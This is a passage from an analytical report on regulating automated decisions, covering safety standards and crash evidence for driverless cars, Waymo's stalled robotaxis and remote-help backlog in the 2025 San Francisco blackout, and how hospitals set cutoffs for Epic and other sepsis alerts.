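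This makes the standard easier to test. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. RDW, the Dutch authority that approved FSD, is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping. That method would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners, which is more concrete than anything in the British draft.

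Some evidence suggests that driving behaviour predicts crashes. The European Commission tested two measures on recorded drives that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, each picked at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time, and the time left before a potential collision would do so about 83% of the time. Regulators could use such measures to spot a dangerous car before it has hurt many people.

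An examiner can learn more from a driving test about a person than about software. Someone who stops for pedestrians throughout a 40-minute test will almost certainly recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair or a fancy-dress costume. Software that passes the same test might not, and every car running it would make the same mistake. Many respondents raised this concern about wheelchair users, children and people with guide dogs. The behavioural principles therefore need to come with evidence about unusual cases. A few respondents argued that the safety case under Regulation 185 would provide enough evidence of a car's effect on other road users.

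DfT's second inference, that careful cars will make roads safer, also depends on car travel not growing enough to cancel out the benefit. A careful car has fewer crashes per mile than an average driver, but people might give up trains and buses for cheap driverless taxis. If the cars had 40% fewer serious crashes per mile and total car travel doubled, the number of serious crashes could rise.

### Whether a higher bar would delay the benefits

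DfT argues mainly that a higher standard would impose requirements beyond those of Regulation 185, slow approvals and so postpone the safety benefits. Industry respondents added that nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it.

The delay argument depends partly on the period over which injuries are counted. Suppose driverless cars replace traffic that now causes 1,000 serious injuries a year. Cars that meet the lower standard would prevent 400 of them each year. Cars that meet a higher standard would prevent 600 but arrive a year later. Three years after the lower-standard cars arrive, both standards would have prevented 1,200 injuries. After ten years, the higher standard would have prevented 5,400 and the lower one 4,000.

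The result changes if developers improve their cars without being required to. If cars approved under the lower standard reached the higher level after two years on the road, they would prevent 5,600 injuries in ten years, slightly more than under the higher standard. A longer delay would also favour the lower standard, because cars meeting the higher standard would prevent only 3,600 injuries if they took four years to arrive. DfT doesn't estimate the delay or how quickly cars would improve without legal pressure, so its argument is plausible but incomplete.

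DfT cites Waymo, the American robotaxi company, as evidence that driverless cars can already be far safer than an average driver. If that is right, a higher standard would not delay Waymo on safety grounds, though it might delay weaker competitors. DfT could fairly reply that the delay would come from having to prove compliance with a standard nobody has defined. But "careful and competent" has no agreed definition either, and DfT dealt with that by writing a list of behaviours, which it could extend to define a higher standard.

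Raising the standard in stages would avoid much of the conflict. Some respondents proposed that the government reassess the standard regularly as the technology develops. The first cars would then have to meet the international minimum, and later ones would have to match what the best cars had achieved. Developers would know that the standard would rise. A delay would do little harm in the early years, when few driverless cars are on the road, though it would do more if it also held back all later growth.

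DfT is firmer about how to share the risk. The draft principles would rule out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users, even if roads became safer overall. A car that saved many of its own passengers by putting cyclists in more danger could therefore fail, though it might pass a test based only on total injuries. Of the 59 people and organisations who answered a question on this issue, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness.

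### China and the United States

China's mandatory national standard, which takes effect in July 2027, requires an automated system to drive at least as well as a qualified and attentive driver. This is close to the UN's wording. China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft of the global regulation but add more detailed provisions. Greater detail leaves manufacturers less freedom to define a good driver themselves, but it also makes the rules slower to change if the regulator overlooks something.

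The United States has no equivalent standard for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, most of which cover the vehicle itself rather than how it drives. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds an "unreasonable risk", but usually only once the cars are on the road. In effect, manufacturers set the standard for approving their own cars, and NHTSA can overrule them later.

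American officials helped draft the global regulation and praised the result. A country in the relevant treaty is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of a new global regulation, but it can decline by giving written reasons, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In July 2026, NHTSA began to update its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases and on the skills a driverless car should have. The public can comment until July 2027. Because the guidance is voluntary, it would not change the manufacturer's role.

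Many Americans seem to want a stricter standard. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 adults, 68% wanted safety standards for driverless vehicles to be higher than those for ordinary cars, and 3% wanted them to be lower. A majority also strongly supported a "vision test" to check that the car detects people and objects as well as a human driver. Such a test would be much easier to define than careful driving, but it would assess only part of what driving requires.

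### What Waymo's crash record can show

Waymo has the most extensive published crash record of any driverless fleet. DfT cites peer-reviewed research by the company covering 56.7 million miles with no human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. An insurance study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo supplied the data for both studies, but insurance claims depend less on its judgement of what counts as a crash.

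These studies compare Waymo mainly with average drivers, whereas the legal standards refer to careful ones. The gap may be large. If careless, drunk or distracted people drove 10% of all miles and had half of all serious crashes, everyone else would have the other half over 90% of the miles, which is about 56% of the average crash rate. A driverless car with 30% fewer crashes than average would be more dangerous than these careful drivers.

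Waymo's margin is probably wide enough to remain after this correction. To match an 85% reduction, careful drivers would have to drive 90% of the miles and have less than 14% of the serious crashes. That is hard to believe, partly because careless drivers also hit careful ones. The crash record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's fleet was safer overall than a fleet of careful people would have been in the places where it operated.

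Waymo's record is weaker evidence about deaths. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally safe fleet would have a 57% chance of driving 56.7 million miles without one. The record also does not show how the cars would perform in Britain, where people drive on the left and roads are often narrower. The draft British principles would require any comparison with humans to use similar places and circumstances, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's published averages would not meet that requirement.

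A low crash rate also cannot show that each remaining crash was unavoidable, which is the test for cut-ins in Regulation 157. Suppose a driverless car prevents nine crashes that tired people would have caused, but runs over a child whom any attentive driver would have seen. There are far fewer crashes overall, but the car still failed to drive carefully. The law likewise holds a person with 30 years of safe driving answerable for one careless turn. Regulators therefore need to measure the fleet's crash rate and also investigate individual crashes to check whether the car drove carefully.

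Crash statistics also don't measure the disruption that caution can cause. For example, Waymo's cars have blocked streets by stopping when their software could not determine what to do.

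## Waymo's requests for remote help in the San Francisco blackout

When the software in a Waymo robotaxi cannot determine with confidence how to proceed, it can send a request for help to a person in a remote office. If the car waits for the reply in a traffic lane, it holds up the vehicles behind it. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests than its staff could promptly answer, and stalled cars blocked transit vehicles, fire crews and an ambulance.

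### What remote staff can do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks with an unusual arrangement of cones. The software sends a remote agent a query about which lane the cones close. The agent looks at live video from the car and a 3D picture of what its sensors have detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. In harder cases the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it. The software evaluates the advice and may reject it.

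Asking for remote help is a form of abstention, although the car stays in control. The car keeps processing sensor data while it waits, and Waymo reports that the software resolves the vast majority of such situations before it needs the answer. If the software can't resolve the situation, the car may stay where it is. If advice can't get it moving, a roadside crew may have to collect it.

Remote agents do not watch the cars continuously, and Waymo insists that the agents do not drive them. Only a US-based team can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* suggests that a car could count as a driver-assistance system for the few seconds when it is requesting help, with the remote agent sharing responsibility for the driving.

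### The evening of 20 December

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the software also sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the car waited for the reply.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
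| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers report a Waymo blocking the way to another fire; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
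| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble with robotaxis than at any other time that day |

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, totaling at least 53 hours. Many cars must have stopped more than once, though some accounts reported 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo said these stops include ordinary traffic delays.

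After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. A spokesperson said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two more. City records show that first responders moved at least four.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo did not say how many of those crossings followed a confirmation from a remote agent, so the total may include crossings made with remote help.

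*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymos blocked transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

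The city warned that its records leave out many incidents, because staff had more urgent work than documenting them. It also struggled to separate the harm done by stalled cars from that done by the blackout. The obstruction at the substation happened hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog does not explain every blocked street.

### Why the rule failed when many cars needed help

Suppose 800 cars share ten remote agents, and each question takes an agent 30 seconds to answer, so the agents can answer 20 questions a minute. On a normal day each car sends a question every 80 minutes, or 10 a minute across the fleet, so replies come quickly.

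In a blackout, each moving car requests help every 20 minutes, so the fleet of 800 initially sends 40 requests a minute. The agents can answer only 20 a minute, so a backlog grows until half the fleet is waiting. The 400 cars still moving then send requests as fast as the agents can answer them, and each car waits about 20 minutes for help. If only one car had started to send requests more often, it would not have caused a noticeable delay.

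Under Chow's rule for abstention, the cutoff for crossing without help should fall as replies take longer. Suppose an unsafe crossing does 1,000 units of harm, each minute of blocking the junction does 1, and the remote agent is always right. If a reply takes half a minute, the car should cross without one only if crossing is more than 99.95% likely to be safe. If a reply takes 20 minutes, the cutoff falls to 98%. It should arguably fall further, because each request also lengthens the wait for cars later in the queue for help, and a stopped car may be holding up an ambulance.

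Some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a comment published by Stanford CIS, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote agents treat each car separately.

Waymo still had good reason to be cautious, because a wrong move can do far more harm than a delay. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Waymo's rival Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

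### Waymo's explanation and changes

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting it to the size of its fleet. The rule had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's small early fleet would rarely have overwhelmed the remote staff with requests, but the risk grew as the company added cars.

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests for remote help. It also set up an automatic alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals, so it can react sooner. It told city supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many people it had added.

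Marking a blackout is a sound way to reduce requests because it helps the software estimate whether a signal is out. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is out on a normal day, and the software misclassifies one working signal in 1,000 as dark. A signal it classifies as dark then has only about a 50% chance of being out. In an area where 90% of signals have lost power, the chance is over 99.9%. The car can then proceed without requesting help to confirm the outage, at no greater risk of misreading the signal, provided that Waymo removes the mark promptly when power returns. The software still has to predict whether other drivers will give way.

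Waymo also wrote that its cars would now cross such junctions "more decisively", which could mean that it lowered the cutoff as well. It did not publish the old cutoff, the new one, or an error rate for either. According to KQED, Waymo told the city that its cars had made the 7,000 crossings without incident. By the formula used for false alarms in emergency braking, that gives 95% confidence only that the incident rate is below about one in 2,300 crossings. Human agents had also approved an unknown share of the 7,000.

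### What officials asked for and what they got

In January 2026, a judge at the utilities commission asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo first claimed the numbers were confidential. Three weeks later it released the total, but not the length or location of each stop. San Francisco wanted those details to plan for earthquakes and other disasters. It also asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and to make companies test them with city agencies. Waymo answered that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its rulemaking.

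In April, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use California's roads, adopted new rules. Companies must respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). When officials close off an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The DMV can now also limit how many cars a company runs, where they drive or how fast they go. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to negotiate a 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

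A 2024 law already required several of the rules, so they were not mainly a response to the blackout. They would have spared dispatchers the 53-minute call, but a quick answer does not guarantee that the car moves. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer had to get into the Waymo and drive it away.

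California also divided responsibility between two agencies, which let Waymo expand without a public test of whether it could handle another surge. The DMV approved a larger service area in November 2025, a month before the blackout. San Diego's transit agency then filed an objection with the California Public Utilities Commission, citing the blackout and warning that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. In August 2026, the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) dismissed the objection as outside the commission staff's authority, because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. Commission staff had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during disruptions, and they approved the expansion after Waymo described its procedures.

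After Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, San Francisco complained again, and its mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports a proposal for federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

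### What California's disengagement reports counted

For years, California's main public measure of how often automated cars needed help was the annual disengagement report that companies had to file for their test cars. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a case where the system detected a failure in its own technology, or where safety required the test driver to take over immediately. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the reporting requirement more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

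If officials could describe the rule in two ways, companies could also apply it differently. One might report every takeover by a nervous test driver, while another might report only those it considered necessary for safety.

Even with one definition, less caution can lower the count of takeovers, as the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash noted. Suppose a company's test drivers take over 40 times in 10,000 miles, and the car would have coped in 30 of those cases. If the company tells its drivers to wait until they are sure the car is failing, the count falls to 10, although the software is the same and the drivers have less time to prevent a crash. Another company with the same starting figures halves its real failures from 10 to 5 but keeps its drivers cautious, so it reports 35 takeovers and looks much worse than the first, even though it has made its cars safer.

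The reports would also have omitted the blackout, because they did not cover cars operating under a commercial permit and because a request for remote help did not count as a disengagement if automated control stayed on.

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in 2026 because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report miles driven, certain system failures and "immobilizations". During testing they must also report hard braking, which could help reveal false alarms.

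A stop in a traffic lane counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Companies must report how long the immobilization lasted, whether it obstructed emergency crews and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. These reports would have covered some of the worst cases in the blackout. But a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then leaves after a remote agent's advice does not seem to count. By Waymo's figures, at least 96% of the stops on 20 December would have fallen outside the definition. The utilities commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo still claims that its regular reports are confidential.

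### The pressure to ask less often

None of these measures counts requests for help. In 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, which provide over 400,000 rides a week. This staffing sets a rough upper limit on remote help of about 1.8 minutes per ride, including agents' idle time. That is too little for agents to be driving the cars remotely, but enough for them to answer three 30-second questions on every ride.

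If the fleet grew tenfold and each car asked for help as often as before, Waymo would need about 700 agents on duty. Human Progress quotes the newsletter Understanding AI, which called the existing number of agents surprisingly small and important for Waymo's commercial viability. A company that wants to keep the number small can improve the software or let the software act when it is less certain. Both reduce requests, so a regulator would need to know how often cars make mistakes in the cases they no longer refer to a person.

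Waymo says its cars need less help because the software is improving. Its director of product management told San Francisco supervisors that the company analyses demand for remote help in detail and can increase the supply to match. The supply did not keep up on 20 December, though the claim may be true on ordinary days. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

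All seven companies told the senator's office that their cars can drive safely without remote help and would ignore dangerous advice. The office's report cites an NTSB investigation that casts doubt on the second claim. In that case, a Waymo illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a rule that made cars wait for confirmation, unless waiting counts as safe, and it may not have been safe for the person who needed the ambulance.

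Driverless cars also sometimes keep going when they should stop. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*). No published evidence links those incidents to a looser rule for requesting help, but they are a reason not to treat fewer stops as proof of better driving.

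## Sepsis alerts in hospitals and alert fatigue

Hospital software can overload nurses and doctors by warning them about more patients than they have time to assess, much as Waymo's cars requested more help than its remote staff could give during the San Francisco blackout. Many of these warnings concern sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so an alert that catches most cases will also produce many false alarms.

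One of the most widely used sepsis alerts comes from Epic, whose electronic health records run in 56% of US hospitals and health systems. Epic supplies a risk score and a recommended range of cutoffs, and each hospital picks its own cutoff.

### How a score becomes an alert

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that weights facts about a patient, such as age, laboratory results and medication, and converts the total into a risk score. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Epic recommended a cutoff between 5 and 8, according to PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare*.

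At two hospitals in Houston, Texas, a score of 6 from the Epic sepsis model triggers a pop-up that interrupts any doctor or nurse who opens the patient's chart (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*). Staff then have to assess the patient and decide whether to order blood tests, fluids or antibiotics, because the alert doesn't start any treatment. A false alarm takes their time away from other patients and may lead them to give antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them.

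### The test at Michigan Medicine

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the university's own health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. With a cutoff of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
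| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction tool flagged 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives its sensitivity as 33%, its specificity as 83% and its positive predictive value as 12%. Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would need 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours.

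The researchers also calculated the area under the curve, a measure that doesn't depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

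Doctors often recognised sepsis without help from the model. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time. So did 660 of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged. Doctors did not promptly treat the other 183. To reach them, staff would have had to assess 6,971 patients, or 38 for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

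### Epic's reply about the definition of sepsis

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of federal health agencies, and ignored any score that rose only after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

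The definition of sepsis can greatly change a model's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the same Epic model that used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and found an area under the curve of 0.83.

The Michigan approach is more informative for judging an alert, because a warning is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. Michigan researchers later tested the model only on data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, and its accuracy fell to about 53%, HealthITAnalytics reported. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' suspicions. For example, the original model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor was already treating an infection.

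### Whether a better cutoff could rescue the score

Epic also objected to the cutoff of 6. It told Healthcare IT News that this was a low value, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher cutoff would suit ward doctors and nurses (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It said each health system has to balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user.

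This is sound in principle. Under the cost rule, the right cutoff depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and an interruption does less harm when the recipient's job is to check flagged patients. But a cutoff of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases.

A rough calculation shows how little a different cutoff could achieve. Assume that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an area under the curve of 0.63. At a sensitivity of 33%, this predicts that 18% of patients without sepsis would trigger an alert, close to the 17% the researchers found. Other cutoffs would produce roughly these results:

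| Cutoff | Sepsis cases flagged | Other patients flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 80% | 65% | 8% |
| 6, as tested | 33% | 17% | 12% |
| Much higher | 12% | 5% | 15% |

The higher cutoff would spare staff most of the false alarms but miss seven out of eight cases. At another health system, the Epic model also gave fewer false alarms at cutoffs of 8 to 10, but it missed a larger share of cases and warned later than two simpler scoring systems, EHRIntelligence reported.

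### The same cutoff in different conditions

The workload created by a fixed alert cutoff can vary. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted how many alerts a cutoff of 6 would generate before and during the first wave of COVID-19, with at most one alert per patient per day. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

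The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers didn't measure how many alerts were correct. But even correct alerts would have added work when staff had little time to spare. Michigan turned its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

In Houston, the same cutoff produced far fewer alerts, but they were no more useful. Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 emergency department encounters in 2023, and the alert appeared in only 4.9% of them. For sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay, these figures rose to about 42% and 31%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

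Across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Very sick patients often have abnormal test results whether or not they have sepsis, which may make sepsis harder to distinguish from other illnesses. Hospitals with the most sepsis may therefore benefit least from the alert.

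### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method and lets each hospital train the model on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare them fairly, they found the cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

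| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at every site. At the same sensitivity, the original's positive predictive value was 7% to 14%. But one hospital can't safely use another's cutoff. If Michigan adopted Emory's cutoff of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of cases, and perhaps far fewer.

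The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before staff had a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a cutoff that catches 60% of the rest catches only about 42% of the total.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and compared its scores with three common definitions of sepsis. Among 198,494 encounters, there were 5,832 sepsis cases under the definition used in most research, 3,881 under the one used for public health surveillance, and 2,366 under the one used for federal quality reporting. Under the research definition, a cutoff of 9 gave the best balance between misses and false alarms, with a positive predictive value of 11.4%. The value was 6.8% under the quality reporting definition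 and 5.9% under the surveillance definition, though the best cutoff may differ for these two. Whether an alert counts as correct can depend on the definition, so a hospital that sets a target for correct alerts also has to specify which definition it is using.

### What alert fatigue does to a cutoff

The Michigan researchers inferred from the number of alerts that the original model created "a large burden of alert fatigue". The validation studies of Epic's model counted alerts and cases, but didn't measure whether staff ignored a larger share of alerts as the number grew.

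A large trial of a different sepsis alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia did record how staff responded. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered them, and doctors for 72%, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews. Fatigue is one possible reason for the missing acknowledgements, but some staff may have been busy or already treating the patient.

If staff respond less often as alerts multiply, lowering the cutoff can mean fewer patients get help. Suppose a low cutoff flags 80% of sepsis cases but produces so many alerts that staff act on only half of them. They then respond to 40% of cases. If a higher cutoff flags only 60% of cases but staff act on 80% of the alerts, they respond to 48%. A hospital therefore needs to know the response rate as well as the model's accuracy to find the best cutoff.

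Hospitals can also reduce the number of alerts without changing the cutoff. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours. This greatly reduced the total, but the share of correct alerts remained low. Ostermayer and colleagues suggest testing different cutoffs for nurses and doctors, which is close to what Epic recommended.

Another option is to send alerts to people who have time to handle them. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, sent alerts from a different Epic score, which predicts general deterioration, directly to its rapid response teams. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that mortality fell by 18%. The hospitals introduced the score and the new way of responding together, so the result, though encouraging, is not evidence that fewer alerts improved care.

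### Cutoffs based on staff time

Some developers advise hospitals to choose an alert cutoff that fits the time their staff have. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested a model developed at Duke University on records from four emergency departments in Ohio. At the largest, a cutoff of 0.1 would have produced 147 alerts a day, with about one in 47 correct. Raising the cutoff to 0.6 would have reduced this to 29 alerts a day, with one in five correct, and still caught 84% of cases, but the average warning time would have fallen from 7.1 hours to 4.2.

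If each assessment takes ten minutes, assessments would take more than 24 hours of staff time a day at the lower cutoff and less than five at the higher one. Valan and colleagues conclude that managers can adjust the cutoff to match what front-line staff can handle. They recommend a silent trial first, in which clinicians check whether the flagged patients deserve a review.

A limit on workload is easy to understand and prevents the hospital from promising checks that nobody has time to do. But it makes the cutoff depend on the staffing budget. If a hospital removes a nurse and raises the cutoff to compensate, it will miss more patients even though sepsis is as dangerous as before, and nobody has to decide openly that the saving is worth it.

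### Calculating net benefit

A hospital can make that decision explicit by calculating net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false alarms from the value of correct alerts. It first chooses a threshold probability, p, the lowest risk of sepsis at which an assessment is worthwhile. A hospital willing to assess 19 patients without sepsis to find one with it has a threshold of 1 in 20, or 5%. Each false alarm then counts as 1/19 of a correct alert. In general,

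net benefit = correct alerts / patients − (false alarms / patients) × p / (1 − p).

At Mass General Brigham, a cutoff of 9 would produce about 24 correct alerts and 187 false alarms per 1,000 patients. With a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is 24 − 187/19, or about 14 per 1,000, equivalent to finding 14 sepsis cases with no false alarms. Flagging everyone would find all 29 cases but create 971 false alarms, for a net benefit of about −22, which is worse than the score of zero for having no alerts.

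If the hospital were willing to assess at most four patients without sepsis for each one with it, the threshold would be 20%, and the net benefit of the same alerts would be 24 − 187/4, or about −23. A graph of net benefit at different thresholds is called a decision curve. Dutta and colleagues drew one for the new Epic model and found that the model was beneficial only at low thresholds, where false alarms carry little weight.

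The net benefit calculation can overstate an alert's value, because it gives full credit for finding patients whom doctors have already recognised. If doctors would have treated 18 of the 24 patients promptly without an alert, only six of the alerts would be useful, and the net benefit would be about −4 even at a threshold of 5%. The calculation also does not account for alerts that staff ignore, unless the hospital measures responses and includes them.

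Dutta and colleagues report net benefit, which is unusual. Wong, Ostermayer, Valan and their respective colleagues instead report predictive values or alerts per case. Those figures help a manager plan shifts, but they don't account for how many false alarms a detected case is worth. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. Without that validation, a hospital cannot calculate net benefit for its own alerts and has little basis for setting a limit on workload.

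### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

Most of the studies above measured how well a model predicts sepsis, not whether patients did better. The Saudi trial, SCREEN, measured deaths among 60,055 patients between 2019 and 2021. Its alert used a simple rule instead of machine learning. It warned staff if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The hospitals switched on the alerts in one group of wards after another, in random order. In the wards still waiting, the software recorded alerts but didn't show them to staff.

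Before statistical adjustment, 3.2% of patients with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those without them. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. Some adjustment was necessary because wards switched to visible alerts during the pandemic, and the patients changed. For example, 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of those without visible alerts. The apparent benefit therefore depends on whether the adjustment was correct.

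The trial also found possible harms. With visible alerts, the adjusted odds of starting kidney replacement therapy were 20% higher, and the odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotic treatment, were 30% higher. But new infections with drug-resistant organisms were less common. A hospital that counts only the time spent on false alarms would miss these effects.

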